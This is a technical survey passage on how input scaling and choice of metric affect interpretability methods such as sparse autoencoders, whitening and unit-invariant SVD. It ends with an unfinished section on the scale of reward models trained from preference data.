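Fisher metrics measure the effect of a step but ignore how often the data take such a step. Lucius Bushnaq, one of the critics of the causal inner product, and colleagues combined the two in *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024). Their method works backwards from the output and finds new coordinates for each layer:

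1. Whiten the layer's activations, after dropping directions with almost no variance.
2. Compute the Jacobian J from the whitened activations to the next layer's new coordinates, and average JᵀJ over the data.
3. Rotate to the eigenvectors of this average, and scale each coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue.
4. Drop the coordinates that have almost no effect on the next layer.

Let C be the covariance of the activations and let E be the average of JᵀJ in the original coordinates. The directions that the method finds satisfy

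CEv = μv

This is the earlier equation for PCA in a metric G, with E in place of G. An invertible linear map A changes C to ACAᵀ and E to A⁻ᵀEA⁻¹, so the eigenvalues μ stay the same and each v becomes Av. The ranking of the directions therefore doesn't depend on the coordinates, as it does in ordinary PCA. The eigenvalues also aren't all equal, as they are after whitening, so some directions still rank above others. Only the cutoff for small variances can make the result depend on scale again.

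When the model has a single output wᵀh, E is wwᵀ, and the only direction with a nonzero eigenvalue is Cw. This is the same direction we got earlier by converting the readout vector w. Its eigenvalue is the variance of the output.

| Metric or method | What it compares | Linear or other maps that leave the result the same | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| K⁻¹ | Readout vectors at the last layer | Every invertible linear map | One covariance matrix per model |
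| K | Directions at the last layer | Every invertible linear map | The same |
| F(h), or JᵀFJ at earlier layers | Small steps from one input | Every smooth, invertible map | A new matrix, or passes through the network, for each input |
| JᵀFJ averaged over data | Directions | Every invertible linear map | Passes through the network for many inputs |
| Local interaction basis | Directions ranked by variance and effect | Every invertible linear map, without the variance cutoff | Jacobians between layers for many inputs |

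Bushnaq and colleagues found that the invariant coordinates gave sparser interactions between features than PCA in a network trained on modular addition and in a CIFAR-10 classifier. In language models, they found no substantial improvement in sparsity or interpretability. One likely reason is that the method finds at most as many features as the layer has dimensions, whereas language models seem to represent many more.

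## Sparse autoencoders and the scale of their inputs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn many more features than a layer has dimensions, which the local interaction basis cannot. It is a small network that researchers train on another network's activations. It rebuilds each activation h from a few of its m learned features:

fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼᵀ(h − b) + cⱼ)

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + … + f_m d_m

The encoder row eⱼ is a readout vector that computes the coefficient fⱼ, and the decoder vector dⱼ is the direction that feature j adds to the activation. Training minimizes the average of

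‖h − ĥ‖² + β(f₁ + … + f_m)

The second term, an L1 penalty, pushes most coefficients to zero. TopK SAEs drop this term and keep only the k largest coefficients for each input.

### Where scale enters

Multiplying every activation by an invertible matrix D changes the squared error of a residual r from rᵀr to rᵀGr, with G = DᵀD as before. If D stretches one direction by a factor of 100 and leaves another unchanged, an error in the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error as an equal error in the second. Even without rescaling, an SAE can reduce its squared error most by reconstructing the directions in which the activations vary most.

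The L1 penalty depends on the lengths of the decoder vectors, because doubling dⱼ and halving fⱼ halves feature j's penalty without changing the reconstruction. Developers therefore usually fix every decoder vector at length 1, which makes the coefficient fⱼ the length of the feature's contribution in units of activation. Rescaling all activations by the same factor then changes the balance between the squared error and the penalty. For example, doubling the activations multiplies the error by four and the penalty by two. TopK selection keeps the same features under this rescaling, but unequal factors can change which features it keeps because they change the relative lengths it compares.

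Suppose feature A adds 3 to the first coordinate and feature B adds 2 to the second. Half of the inputs contain only A, the other half contain only B, and an SAE without biases has room for one feature. A decoder vector at an angle θ to the first axis leaves an average squared error of (9 sin²θ + 4 cos²θ)/2. This is smallest at θ = 0, so the SAE learns A. Halving the unit of the second coordinate turns B's 2 into a 4, so the best angle becomes 90 degrees and the SAE learns B.

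| Unit of coordinate 2 | Sizes of A and B | Error if the SAE learns A | Error if it learns B | Feature given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 and 2 | 2 | 4.5 | B |
| Half as large | 3 and 4 | 8 | 4.5 | A |

If an SAE has room for both features and an L1 penalty with weight β, the best coefficient for a feature of size a is a − β/2, or zero if that is negative. At β = 5, the SAE uses A and drops B in the original units. It uses both after the change of unit, and drops both if all activations are then halved. A TopK SAE with k = 1, given an input that contains both features, keeps A in the original units and B in the new ones.

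### One factor for all coordinates

The usual preprocessing rescales activations only by a common factor. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) subtracts the mean activation, divides by a single root-mean-square value and keeps decoder vectors at length 1, so the same β can be used for layers with different overall scales. Rotating the activations doesn't change the objective either, because the encoder rows and decoder vectors can rotate with them.

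Rotations and a common factor are also the exact symmetries of an RMSNorm residual stream, so the usual preparation suits that stream. It doesn't suit ReLU neurons or activations taken after a normalization's gains, because each of their coordinates can be rescaled separately without changing the network's output, provided the weights compensate. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) acknowledges that when sparse dictionaries are trained on unembedding rows, centering and one scale factor leave the learned features dependent on how each coordinate's scale is split between the final normalization's gains and the unembedding matrix.

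Some researchers standardize each coordinate instead, as in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). This removes the coordinates' separate scale factors but makes the result depend on the choice of axes. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, object to standardizing residual stream coordinates for this reason. It may be hard to tell from a finished SAE how its inputs were scaled. For example, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) folds the mean and standard deviation of the inputs into the SAE's weights after training, so the SAE accepts raw activations.

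Even when the scale of the inputs is well defined, the share of variance explained can be a misleading measure of how well an SAE works. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied models in which a few very large values put most of the variance along the first principal component. If that component holds a share p of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − p) times the unexplained share of the total. The paper's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

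### The same information at different scales

In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) used data with known true features to test how scale affects feature recovery. They built each input from two of 16 random directions in eight dimensions, then stretched the coordinates by unequal factors. The stretch is invertible, so it removes no information. They mapped the learned features back to the original coordinates, matched them to the true ones and averaged the cosine similarities between the matched pairs.

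| Largest stretch divided by smallest | Average cosine with the true features |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.51 |

A separate experiment shows that the weighting of errors accounts for only part of this loss. With a ratio of 100, the average cosine was 0.48 for ordinary training. It rose to 0.82 when Xiao and Wilson undid the stretch completely, but only to 0.63 when they undid it just in the squared error, because the encoder still received stretched inputs.

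Equalizing the scales can also make the results worse. When the true features were sparse directions in the stretched coordinates, undoing the stretch lowered the average cosine from 0.84 to 0.48. The SAE did best in the coordinates used to generate the features, but nobody knows which coordinates those are for a language model.

### Training on whitened activations

Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested whitening as a general solution. They trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and TopK SAEs on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Gemma-2-2B, using two dictionary sizes and several levels of sparsity. They report 40 configurations, each trained with and without PCA whitening, but the settings they list combine to only 20, so 40 is probably the number of trained SAEs, counting both versions.

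The SAEs were scored on SAEBench, a set of standard tests. Sparse probing measures how accurately a single feature can classify texts in 35 tasks. Spurious-correlation removal tests whether deleting 20 features stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession. Targeted perturbation tests whether deleting the features tied to one class lowers the classifier's accuracy on that class but not on the others.

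| Measure | ReLU, ordinary | ReLU, whitened | TopK, ordinary | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious-correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |

Whitening improved sparse probing by about 7 per cent for both ReLU and TopK SAEs, and explained variance fell by about 5 per cent. For ReLU SAEs, scores rose by 54 per cent on spurious-correlation removal and 372 per cent on targeted perturbation, but neither score changed significantly for TopK SAEs. The large percentage gains started from low scores, and the whitened ReLU SAEs still did worse than ordinary TopK SAEs on both measures.

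The ReLU comparison may also confound the effect of whitening with a change in sparsity. Both conditions used the same three values of β, but whitening changes the lengths that the penalty acts on, so it may have changed how many features were active. TopK fixes the maximum number of active features, so the gain in sparse probing for TopK SAEs is the clearest evidence that whitening helps.

The method does not remove scale from the whole objective. The SAE reads and rebuilds whitened activations, but Sarawatula and Klindt undo the whitening before they compute the squared error. If zₖ is whitened component k and λₖ is its original variance, that error is, apart from the small ridge,

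λ₁(z₁ − ẑ₁)² + λ₂(z₂ − ẑ₂)² + …

This is the ordinary error in the original units, and it still favours directions with a large variance. In the example with room for one feature, whether the SAE learns A or B would still depend on the unit after whitening of this kind, because the SAE could produce the same reconstructions as before and each would have the same error. Whitening does change the lengths that the L1 penalty and TopK selection compare, as well as the path that training takes. A feature can now be among the k largest because it is large relative to the usual variation in its direction, even if it reduces the squared error less than a feature that is left out. That may explain why reconstruction got worse.

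### Later tests of whitening

Delisle and Tan compared the reconstructions of ordinary and whitened TopK SAEs in four models.

| Model | Change in error outside the first component | Change in total error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −39% | +142% |
| GPT-2 | −1.6% | +13% |
| Pythia-1.4B | −1.4% | +5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | +1.2% | +12% |

Whitening raised the total error in every model, consistent with the fall in explained variance that Sarawatula and Klindt found. It clearly improved the reconstruction outside the first component only in Qwen, where that component holds about 99.9 per cent of the variance. Delisle and Tan did almost as well there with a milder remedy, subtracting the first component before training and adding it back afterwards. This cut the error outside that component by 38 per cent and also lowered the total error.

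Whitening can also reduce the number of dead features, which never become active. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) traces most of them to activations whose mean is large compared with their spread. Before training, a feature that points away from the mean gets a negative input to its ReLU for every activation. Subtracting the mean cut the share of features dead at the start from 98 to under 5 per cent in AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure. In a few layers, where a small number of directions held most of the variance, some features were still dead, and whitening eliminated these.

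Xiao and Wilson's results conflict more directly with the gain in sparse probing. On their synthetic data, ZCA whitening identified the active features better than their own method in 34 of 36 comparisons. But on the final activations of three small language models, it gave the worst reconstructions of the five ways they tried of preparing the data. After whitening, the best single feature for each class was also little better than guessing. When sorting news articles by topic with Qwen2.5-0.5B, these features had an average AUROC of 0.53 with whitening, compared with 0.83 without it and 0.5 for guessing.

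Small samples may explain much of this failure. Xiao and Wilson estimated each covariance from 2,400 texts, with one activation per text and 896 to 1,024 dimensions. By the rule for uncorrelated coordinates given earlier, sampling error alone would make whitening stretch some directions four to five times as much as others. The ratio would be at most 1.7 for Sarawatula and Klindt, who used 20,480 activations in 768 dimensions and 32,768 activations in 2,304 dimensions. Individual whitened coordinates were also poor classifiers even before Xiao and Wilson trained an SAE on them, so whitening caused at least part of the damage. Repeating the SAEBench tests with covariances estimated from samples of different sizes would show whether sample size accounts for the disagreement.

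### Matching features by cosine

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points learn partly different features. Researchers usually identify the shared features by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares one-to-one matching with matching each feature to its nearest vector, and finds that the two methods mostly agree. Later work, including *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), often counts two features as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7.

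The cosine between two decoder vectors depends on the metric, so rescaling individual coordinates can change which features count as the same. With a matching threshold of 0.7, the vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1) do not match, because their cosine is 0.60. Halving the second coordinate changes them to (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), which do match, with a cosine of 0.88. Comparing an SAE trained on whitened activations with an ordinary one therefore requires converting both sets of decoder vectors to the same coordinates and stating which metric the cosine uses.

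Centering the activations, by subtracting their mean, also matters. Brzozowski and Chung grouped activations from Pythia-160M into clusters and found that the average cosine between the cluster centres fell from 0.36 to 0.002 after centering. Some SAEs have decoder vectors built from such centres. Without centering, these SAEs can look stable across runs merely because all their decoder vectors point roughly towards the mean.

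A dominant direction can also make important features look unstable. In five models with a very large first component, Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much deleting each one harmed the model's predictions. Only 5 to 11 per cent of the top 50 had a match in another run, compared with 47 to 63 per cent of all features. This happens because a TopK SAE can rebuild the large component in many ways. For example, a contribution of length 100 can come from one feature along the component, or from two features at 60 degrees on either side of it, each with a coefficient of 100, whose sideways parts cancel. The two coefficients add up to 200 instead of 100, which an L1 penalty discourages but TopK does not. Adding an L1 penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2 raised the share of matched top features from 6 to 95 per cent, with almost no change in reconstruction.

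Two features whose decoder vectors have a high cosine may still do different things, because they may be active on different inputs. Li tested this in two image models by deleting a feature, separately deleting its match from another SAE, and comparing the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. When Li kept the decoder vectors but shuffled the encoder rows among them, every pair had a cosine of 1 and none passed.

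Li also gives a formula for the corresponding difference at the layer where the deletion takes place:

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two features' decoder vectors, ρ is the cosine between their lists of coefficients over all inputs, and r is the ratio of the lengths of those lists. For a given c, the smallest possible difference is 1 − c². For two features that just meet the usual matching threshold of 0.7, this is 0.51, even if they are active on exactly the same inputs. For the difference to fall to a quarter, c must be at least 0.87.

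Correlating two features' coefficients over the same inputs compares the features without requiring a choice of metric, just as correlating the scores of two readout vectors does. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) matched features by decoder cosine and by their patterns of activity over 50,000 images, and both methods gave the same ranking of training methods. Matching by activity is still affected by input scale, because the features each SAE learns depend on the scale of its training inputs.

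## Dimensionless quantities and unit-invariant decompositions

The correlation between two features' coefficients doesn't depend on their units, because dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations cancels the units. Physicists call such a number dimensionless. An analyst can combine quantities with different units into dimensionless ones and study only those, instead of choosing a metric for the original quantities. Physicists have worked this way for more than a century.

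### The Buckingham Pi theorem

In 1914 the physicist Edgar Buckingham published a theorem that gives the number of independent dimensionless quantities in a problem. It applies to any law that relates n positive quantities and holds in every system of units. The unit of each quantity is a product of powers of base units, such as the kilogram, the metre and the second. The exponent matrix B lists these powers, with one row per base unit and one column per quantity. If B has rank r, the law can be rewritten as a relation among n − r independent dimensionless products.

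Take the force F on a ball of diameter D that moves at speed v through a fluid with density ρ and viscosity μ:

| | F | v | D | ρ | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Length | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Time | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

A product of powers of these quantities is dimensionless if its list of exponents p satisfies Bp = 0, which means that every base unit cancels. B has rank 3, so there are 5 − 3 = 2 independent solutions. The choices p = (0, 1, 1, 1, −1) and p = (1, −2, −2, −1, 0) give

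Re = ρvD/μ and C = F/(ρv²D²)

Re is the Reynolds number. The law becomes C = φ(Re), where the unknown function φ has one input instead of four. For a ball 0.1 metres wide moving through water at 1 metre per second, Re is 1,000 × 1 × 0.1/0.001 = 100,000. In grams, centimetres and seconds, Re is 1 × 100 × 10/0.01 = 100,000 again. A ball half as wide at twice the speed has the same Re, and therefore the same C and force.

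Taking logarithms turns the theorem into ordinary linear algebra. Let x be the vector of logarithms of the five numbers. A change of units adds a vector of the form Bᵀc to x, and the logarithm of a dimensionless product, pᵀx, stays the same because pᵀBᵀc = (Bp)ᵀc = 0.

The theorem doesn't determine which dimensionless products to use. We could replace Re by Re², or C by C × Re² = Fρ/μ². Switching between complete sets of products applies an invertible linear map to their logarithms. PCA, cosines and distances computed from these logarithms therefore still depend on which set we use, so the analyst still has to choose a metric.

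### Learning from dimensionless inputs

Villar, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensionless machine learning*, use the theorem to build models whose predictions are consistent under any change of units. They make the inputs dimensionless before fitting the model and leave the rest of the learning method unchanged. In the example of the ball, the model would learn C from Re, and multiplying its prediction by ρv²D² would give a force in whatever units the inputs had. They discuss gains in accuracy inside and outside the range of the training data, with simple numerical examples from physics and ecology. Gains outside that range make sense, because a large ball in oil can have the same Reynolds number as a small one in water.

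Bakarji, Callaham and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensionally Consistent Learning with Buckingham Pi*, use data to choose the dimensionless products that best collapse the measurements onto a simpler relation, with the Buckingham Pi theorem as a constraint. One of their methods forms the products in the first layer of a neural network. They tested their methods on a bead on a rotating hoop, the flow of a fluid along a surface and convection in a heated fluid, all problems for which physicists already knew suitable products. *AI Buckingham* (2026) uses AI agents to look for dimensionless laws.

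When the aim is prediction, an analyst can choose the products that fit best, but this gives no general rule for measuring similarity. The method also depends on a complete list of quantities. If the analyst left viscosity out of the example, only C would remain, and the theorem would wrongly imply that C is the same for every ball and every speed.

### A singular value decomposition without units

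The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as A = USVᵀ. The columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors, and the diagonal matrix S holds the singular values. For a centered data table, the columns of V are the principal components, and the squared singular values are proportional to the variances along them. Rotations leave the singular values unchanged, but rescaling a row or column can change them.

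*A Generalized Matrix Inverse that is Consistent with Respect to Diagonal Transformations* (Uhlmann, 2026; first published in 2018) defines a version of the SVD with the opposite property. It multiplies the rows and columns by positive factors so that the product of the nonzero entries in each row and column has magnitude 1, then applies the ordinary SVD. If A has no zeros, the scaled matrix can be computed directly by taking the logarithm of each entry's magnitude, subtracting the row and column means of these logarithms, adding their overall mean, exponentiating, and restoring the entry's sign.

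For A = [[16, 1], [4, 4]], the steps are:

1. The geometric mean of each row is 4. Dividing by it gives [[4, 0.25], [1, 1]].
2. The geometric means of the columns are now 2 and 0.5. Dividing by them gives X = [[2, 0.5], [0.5, 2]], whose rows and columns all have a product of 1.
3. The singular values of X are 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 and 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

If we multiply the first row of A by 10, its geometric mean becomes 40. Dividing the new row by 40 gives the same normalized row as before, so X and its singular values stay the same.

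| Matrix | Ordinary singular values | Unit-invariant singular values |
|---|---|---|
| [[16, 1], [4, 4]] | 16.61 and 3.61 | 2.5 and 1.5 |
| First row multiplied by 10 | 160.4 and 3.74 | 2.5 and 1.5 |
| Rows rotated by 45 degrees | 16.61 and 3.61 | 1.41 and 1.41 |

The last row shows that rotation changes the unit-invariant singular values. Rotating mixes the matrix's two rows into (20, 5)/√2 and (−12, 3)/√2, and scaling then gives [[1, 1], [−1, 1]], whose singular values are equal. The singular values in Uhlmann's decomposition depend on the choice of axes but not on their scales, whereas those in the ordinary SVD depend on the scales but are unchanged by rotation.

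We can use the Buckingham Pi theorem to see what the new singular values measure. If every row and column of a 2 × 2 matrix [[a, b], [c, d]] has its own unit, the exponent matrix has rank 3, because multiplying both rows by a factor and dividing both columns by it leaves the entries unchanged. The four entries therefore have 4 − 3 = 1 independent dimensionless product, ad/(bc). This product is 16 in the example, and its fourth root is the 2 in X.

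These symmetries match those of a weight matrix between two layers of ReLU neurons, where every row and column can have its own factor, but not those of a data table, where a change of units affects only the columns. Scaling the table's rows would also erase how large each input's activation is. Uhlmann describes a one-sided version that, for a data table, would divide each column by its length and leave the rows unchanged. If the columns are centered, the squares of the scaled table's singular values are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, so this version is PCA on standardized features.

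### Zeros and near-zeros

Zeros have no logarithm, so the direct formula fails if A contains any. Uhlmann instead uses a result by Uriel Rothblum and Stavros Zenios, which guarantees that exactly one scaled matrix has the required products of nonzero entries. All-zero rows and columns stay unchanged. For any positive a, b and c, the matrix [[a, b], [0, c]] becomes [[1, 1], [0, 1]], which has singular values of 1.62 and 0.62.

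Replacing a zero with a tiny entry can change the singular values greatly. If we replace the zero in [[1, 1], [0, 1]] with 0.00000001, the dimensionless product is 100 million, its fourth root is 100, and the singular values jump to 100.01 and 99.99. Uhlmann notes that one cannot handle zeros by taking a limit. This matters for networks because pruned weights are exactly zero while unpruned ones may be nearly zero, and rounding can turn one into the other.

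Uhlmann uses the same scaling to define a matrix inverse for equations with many solutions. The usual choice, the Moore–Penrose inverse, gives the solution with the smallest sum of squares, so the solution depends on the units. Suppose we want the smallest change in activation that raises the score wᵀh by 2. With w = (1, 1), the Moore–Penrose answer is (1, 1). If we multiply the first coordinate of every activation by 10, w becomes (0.1, 1) and the answer becomes (0.198, 1.98), or (0.02, 1.98) in the old units.

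For a single score, Uhlmann's inverse divides the required increase of 2 equally among the d coordinates, so coordinate j moves by 2/(d wⱼ). This is the same change whatever units the coordinates are measured in. But the rule can produce very large steps along coordinates that have little effect on the score. If w = (1, 0.001), for example, the second coordinate must move by 1,000 to contribute its share.

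An earlier, longer version, *Unit Consistency, Generalized Inverses, and Effective System Design Methods* (Uhlmann, 2016), recommends changing the units of a system's inputs as a general test for errors. If the new output isn't the old output expressed in the new units, some component is faulty or depends on a hidden choice of scale. The function-preserving experiments on networks follow the same logic.

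### Gradient steps that respect rescaling

Rescaling a ReLU network's neurons leaves its function unchanged but changes how it trains. *Unit-Consistent (UC) Adjoint for GSD and Backprop in Deep Learning Applications* (Uhlmann, 2026) proposes fixing this by changing the training step. If rescaling changes a weight matrix W to S₂WS₁⁻¹, where S₁ and S₂ are diagonal, its gradient G changes to S₂⁻¹GS₁. Ordinary gradient descent subtracts ηG from W, where η is the step size, even though W and G scale in opposite ways.

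Uhlmann writes W = D₁W′D₂, where W′ is the scaled matrix from the unit-invariant SVD and D₁ and D₂ are diagonal. Taking the gradient step on W′ and converting the result back gives

W_new = W − η D₁²GD₂²

This step changes under rescaling in the same way as W, so two rescaled copies of a network still compute the same function after taking it.

Suppose a network with output u ReLU(vx) is trained on the input x = 1 with a step size of 0.1, and the loss rises by 1 per unit of output. The weights u = v = 1 and the weights u = 10, v = 0.1 both give an output of 1.

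| Starting weights | After an ordinary step | New output | After Uhlmann's step | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 10 and 0.1 | 9.99 and −0.9 | 0 | 9 and 0.09 | 0.81 |

The ordinary step makes v negative in the second network, so the ReLU returns zero and the neuron stops responding to this input.

Uhlmann suggests that such training could make normalization layers unnecessary, but reports no experiments. The method is hard to apply to current language models because their residual connections can only add vectors that have the same scale, and their normalization layers and softmax break the symmetry altogether.

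The paper also proposes replacing Wᵀ with W′ᵀ during backpropagation, but the proof for the new step assumes ordinary gradients. With the replacement, the error signals no longer change under rescaling, so the matrix computed from them would not change as G does, and the proof would no longer cover the formula with D₁². Anyone testing the method therefore needs to keep the ordinary backward pass or derive a different step.

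### Products of weights along paths

The product of the weights along a path through a ReLU network does not change when hidden neurons are rescaled, because the factor on each neuron's incoming weight cancels against its inverse on the outgoing weight. In the network u ReLU(vx + b), the path from the input has the product uv and the path from the bias has the product ub. The output is the sum of the active paths' products, each multiplied by the input where the path starts, or by 1 if it starts at a bias.

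The products alone don't quite determine the function. The weights u = v = 1 and u = v = −1 both have the product 1, but the first network returns only positive inputs and the second only negative ones. Lebeurrier and colleagues note that the signs of the weights are also needed.

A ResNet-18 image classifier has about 10⁵³ paths, too many to list their products. PathCond, a method by Lebeurrier and colleagues, uses the products indirectly. Before training, it looks for the rescaling that makes gradient descent on the weights behave as much as possible like gradient descent on the path products. It searches over the logarithms of the neurons' scaling factors, in which its criterion is convex, and needs only one backward pass and a few quick rounds of adjustment.

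On CIFAR-10, fully connected networks reached 99 per cent training accuracy in up to 1.5 times fewer epochs (passes through the data) after this rescaling. A convolutional network reached a best test accuracy of 80 per cent with rescaling and 77 per cent without it. Computing the rescaling factors took at most about as long as one epoch. The benefit was largest for small learning rates and for networks whose layers differ in width. Lebeurrier and colleagues leave transformers to future work.

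These results show that one can use an invariant quantity to choose a good starting scale. PathCond doesn't make training invariant, because it uses ordinary gradient descent after the initial adjustment. Uhlmann's step would make it invariant, but neither paper compares the two methods.

### A unit-free ratio for adversarial examples

Adding up paths gives a quantity small enough to compute. Armenta compares networks using a "knowledge matrix", in which each entry is the sum of the active paths' contributions to one class from one input coordinate or from the biases. Each row therefore adds up to that class's score, or logit. For an ImageNet classifier, the matrix is 1,000 × 150,529.

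Armenta measures how this matrix and the logits change between two images. Let d_M be the square root of the sum of squared changes in the matrix, and let d_L be the Euclidean distance between the two lists of logits. The ratio

A = (d_L/d_M)²

doesn't depend on the scale of the hidden neurons, on a common factor in the logits or on the unit of any input coordinate. Armenta calls it coherence, because it shows whether the changes in a row reinforce or cancel one another. With a single class, changes of 3 and 3 in two entries give 6²/(9 + 9) = 2, while changes of 3 and −3 give 0. If one pixel changes the logits without switching any path on or off, A is exactly 1.

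Armenta calculated this ratio for adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The table shows the median for six attack methods.

| Attack | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 0.113 | 0.192 | 0.228 |
| PGD | 0.100 | 0.216 | 0.203 |
| FGSM | 0.030 | 0.061 | 0.050 |
| CW | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.037 |
| Square | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.018 |
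| DeepFool | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.011 |

These medians are all well below 1, so most of the change in the matrix cancels out in the logits. This isn't true of every network, since PGD had a median of 1.72 on AlexNet and 1.25 on VGG. The one-pixel value is a weak baseline for attacks that change the whole image. Random changes of the same size would better show whether the low values are typical of attacks.

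The order of the attacks mostly reflects how far they push the logits. DeepFool, CW and Square stop soon after the predicted class changes, whereas PGD and APGD continue up to a fixed limit. Rankings by the ratio were similar across six networks, with a Kendall's W of 0.92 (1 is full agreement), but rankings by d_L alone were even more similar, at 0.97. On a larger set of images and three networks, the ratio gave the more consistent rankings, at 0.97 against 0.82 for d_L. The ratio therefore seems to add some information to the logits, though not consistently.

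Armenta doesn't claim that the ratio can detect attacks, and the knowledge matrix did worse than ordinary activations in the detection test mentioned earlier, which used AlexNet on CIFAR-10. With the best detector for each attack, activations from the last hidden layer had an average AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.798 for the matrix, and they did better on all 16 attacks. The matrix's invariance to rescaling doesn't help a detector that is fitted to and used on the same copy of a network, because the scale doesn't change.

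### Applying the theorem to activations

Villar, Bakarji and their colleagues work with physical measurements, and none of the studies described here applies the Buckingham Pi theorem to a language model's activations. One obstacle is that hidden coordinates have no declared units from which to build the exponent matrix. The analyst must first choose a class of transformations, and the number of dimensionless products depends on that choice. The table assumes that the network's output has a fixed unit and that no entry is zero.

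| Quantities | Free factors | Independent dimensionless products | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One activation of d ReLU neurons | d | 0 | None |
| The same neurons on n inputs | d | (n − 1)d | A neuron's value on one input divided by its value on another |
| One activation and a readout vector | d | d | wⱼhⱼ, the contribution of neuron j to the score |
| An m × n matrix of weights between hidden layers | m + n − 1 | (m − 1)(n − 1) | ad/(bc) |

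A single ReLU activation vector therefore contains no dimensionless information beyond which neurons are active. Comparisons need other inputs or the network's weights, which is why standardization uses a whole dataset and path products use several layers. In an RMSNorm residual stream, the coordinates can be rescaled only by a common factor, so the theorem gives d − 1 ratios of coordinates. But rotations change these ratios, and the theorem doesn't cover rotations because they are not changes of units. Cosines suit that stream better because rotations preserve them.

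Ratios also fail when the denominator is close to zero. A neuron with a value of 0.001 on the reference input and 1 on another gives a ratio of 1,000, and if the ReLU sets the reference value to zero, the ratio is undefined. Armenta had to exclude pairs of images whose logits had hardly changed. Excluding failed attacks as well lowered the median of d_M/d_L by 12 to 39 per cent in three tests on VGG. Dividing by the neuron's standard deviation over many inputs is safer, because the standard deviation is zero only if the neuron has the same value on all of them.

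A ratio also needs a meaningful zero. On a scale from 0 to 4, the top rating is twice the middle one, but if the same scale is numbered from 1 to 5, it is only 1.67 times as large. Renumbering the scale this way doesn't change the differences between ratings, so a ratio of two differences depends on neither the zero nor the unit.

Taking logarithms turns each neuron's scale factor into a shift, which we can remove by subtracting the neuron's mean logarithm over the dataset. This requires positive values, but residual stream coordinates take both signs and ReLU neurons are often zero. Adding a small constant first avoids taking the logarithm of zero but makes the result depend on the neuron's unit again, as a fixed ridge does in whitening. For example, after adding 0.01, the natural logarithms of activations 1 and 0.1 differ by 2.22. If we divide the neuron's activations by 100 and keep the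 same constant, the difference falls to 0.60.

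## The scale of a reward: comparing and combining reward functions

A rating has a unit because someone numbered the steps of the scale. Most reward models instead learn from pairs of responses, and each pair records only which response people preferred, so the zero and unit of the rewards must come from the formula used in training.

### What preferences determine

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*, it sets the probability that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ for a prompt x to

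P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training fits the reward function r to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Replacing r(x, y) by r(x, y) + f(x) changes no probability, because f(x) cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. No other change has this property. Since σ is strictly increasing, two reward functions that give the same probability for every pair also give the same reward differences, so they can differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Preference data therefore do not determine a separate constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues note that developers often fix these constants by making the average reward zero.

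The model determines the scale of the rewards, because a difference of 1 between the rewards of two responses always means odds of e to 1, or about 2.72 to 1, that people prefer the one with the higher reward. If people prefer one response 80 per cent of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 and the difference is ln 4, or about 1.39. Doubling every reward would raise the odds to 16 to 1 and the predicted share to 94 per cent.

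This unit depends on how consistently people choose. Suppose they compare the values u₁ and u₂ of two responses with a random error that follows a logistic distribution with spread s. They choose the first response with probability σ((u₁ − u₂)/s), so training recovers u/s rather than u. If the raters become twice as noisy, the differences in reward halve, even though nobody's values have changed. If people never contradict one another, no finite scale fits best, because enlarging all the differences keeps making the data more probable. The scale then depends on when training stops or on a penalty for large weights. The scale can also affect whether training works, because σ is almost flat for very large differences. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the initial differences a standard deviation of 1.

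### The reward and the penalty coefficient

Developers then train a language model to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model. The standard objective is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model's distribution. Rafailov and colleagues give the best possible policy, that is, the best distribution over responses:

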